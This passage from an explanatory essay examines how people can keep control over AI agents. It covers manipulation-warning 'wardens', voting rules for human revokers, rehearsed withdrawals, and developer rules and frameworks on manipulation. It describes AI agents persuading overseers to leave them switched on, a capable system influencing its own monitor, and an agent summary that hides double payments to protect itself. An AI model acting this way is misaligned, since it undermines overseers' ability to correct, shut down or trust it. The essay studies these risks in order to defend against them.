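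A warden can also be biased, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that one might be more suspicious of some values or groups than others. They don't yet know why the warnings work on people. The advice may help, or people may become more careful when they know that something is watching. If the second explanation is right, a printed notice might work nearly as well. In their simulations, the content of the warnings seemed to matter, but an instruction to be sceptical was also quite effective.

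The experiment didn't test a warden that the adviser was trying to influence, because the adviser's goals concerned only the person. But a warden reads everything the adviser writes, so a capable system might influence both.

The people who rely on a warden could check it much as Gujarat checked its auditors. They would mix in unannounced test conversations that they already knew to be honest or manipulative, and count both the missed warnings and the false ones. A person still has to judge those test conversations without the warden's help, but she can review a small sample in her own time, which is easier than spotting manipulation while it is happening to her.

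### Several revokers

A company might hope to do better with three revokers than with one. Suppose a harmful agent has a 65% chance of persuading each revoker to leave it on, which is about how often advisers got their way without a warden. Suppose also that each revoker has a 5% chance of mistakenly wanting to withdraw a safe agent, and that the three judge independently. The result depends on how many of them it takes to end access.

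| Who must agree to end access | Harmful agent keeps access | Safe agent loses access |
|---|---|---|
| A single revoker | 65% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 14% |
| Two of three | 72% | 0.7% |
| All three | 96% | 0.01% |

Suppose a harmful agent has an independent 65% chance of persuading each of three revokers. If any one of them can revoke its access, the agent must persuade all three to keep it, which has a probability of 0.65³, or 27%. Under majority rule it needs to persuade only two, and the probability is 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³, or 72%. Majority rule is worse at stopping harmful agents than a single revoker, whom the agent has a 65% chance of persuading. By Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, a majority is more reliable than one person when each member is right more than half the time, but less reliable when each is usually wrong. If wardens cut the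 chance of persuading each revoker to 30%, majority rule would let only 22% of harmful agents keep their access.

All of this depends on the three revokers judging independently. If they all react the same way to the same summary, the agent persuades all of them or none, and its chance of keeping its access is 65% under every rule. If that happens half the time and they judge independently the other half, letting any one of them revoke lowers the chance to 46%. A company that can afford either a third revoker or a second source of evidence should usually choose the second source of evidence.

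Letting any one revoker withdraw access alone also nearly triples the rate of wrongful withdrawals, from 5% to 14%. Suppose one agent in ten is harmful and leaving it on does 100 units of harm. The any-one rule is then better than a single revoker as long as a wrongful withdrawal does less than about 45 units of harm. A one-day suspension would probably fall below that threshold, but a suspension that stops a hospital's rota system is much less likely to.

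The rule has other weaknesses. A revoker with a grudge can end access without anyone's agreement, and a rival seller has to mislead only one of the three revokers. Each revoker may also leave the job to the others, in which case the true figures are worse than those in the table. One compromise is to let any revoker suspend access immediately, then require an independent check within a few days, before anyone restores access or ends it permanently.

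### Rehearsed withdrawals

None of these safeguards helps a firm that can't function without its agent. The plumber could freeze the card for one week every quarter to find out whether her firm can manage without the agent. She would discover which supplier accounts the agent had opened, and somebody would stay in practice at ordering boilers. If the agent saves her £4,000 a quarter, the week would cost her about £300.

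She would also learn what withdrawal really costs, which matters because an owner who overestimates the cost is easier to persuade.

Nobody seems to have run a trial of planned AI withdrawals. The suspension of Fable in June 2026 came closest, but it was unplanned, and users had had only three days to come to depend on the model. In a different kind of rehearsal, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged a mock terrorist attack on each operating power reactor every three years to test the plant's guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that opposes the decision, reports in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the NRC revealed in April 2026 that it would phase out this programme. Rehearsals, like inspection hours, are easy to cut because stopping them causes no visible failure.

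A rehearsal can also mislead. If everyone knows the date, the fitters will order extra parts the week before. A temporary withdrawal also doesn't test the pressure that follows a permanent one, because attached users who know their model will be back on Monday have no reason to organise a protest.

### The rules developers write for their models

Developers can try to limit a model's influence on its overseers through training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude not to deceive or manipulate those it answers to (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and its users). Claude should be "only trying to influence their beliefs and actions through legitimate means". It may object openly and decline work it finds abhorrent, but it should not try to prevent a legitimate pause or shutdown by lying, sabotage or escape. For now, Anthropic wants this kind of safety to come before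 Claude's broader ethical judgement, because training may have given the model flawed values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

As a rule of thumb for spotting manipulation, the constitution treats it as a red flag if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset when they find out. A summary that protected the agent by leaving out the double payments would fail this test. A very long and accurate report could pass, because it can change a reader's mind without manipulating her. A habit of praise picked up in training could also pass, because it involves no plan that the model could disclose.

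Anthropic considers some reliance on AI healthy, and compares it to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. It asks that people's trust respond to how reliable the source is. The plumber could ask herself whether she would notice if the agent's work got worse, and whether she would then trust it less.

Anthropic acknowledges that *Claude's Constitution* has limits. The online edition applies to the general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude's behaviour may also fall short of the text. Where the people Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. Anthropic also points out that a model which always submitted to control would be only as good as the people controlling it.

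OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the new version adds a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a way to help models use good judgement while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Two of the revised Spec's five values bear on influence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as being truthful about what the model knows and does, and strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

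According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully meet its new Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in substance and complains that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. One difficult case is an owner who asks her agent whether she should cancel it. Any useful answer will influence her decision about the agent's own access, but refusing to answer would withhold information she needs.

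### Manipulation in safety frameworks and the EU code

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they promise to take if a model has them. The developers have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, preferring to deal with it through the Model Spec and its rules for users. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm.

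The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's definition of manipulation covers influence on people who make high-stakes decisions as well as on large populations. This includes the people who can revoke a system's access, and a system that is harmless to the general public could still do great damage by persuading one regulator to leave it on. A developer would miss this risk by testing only on online volunteers, and would need to test the model on trained overseers as well.
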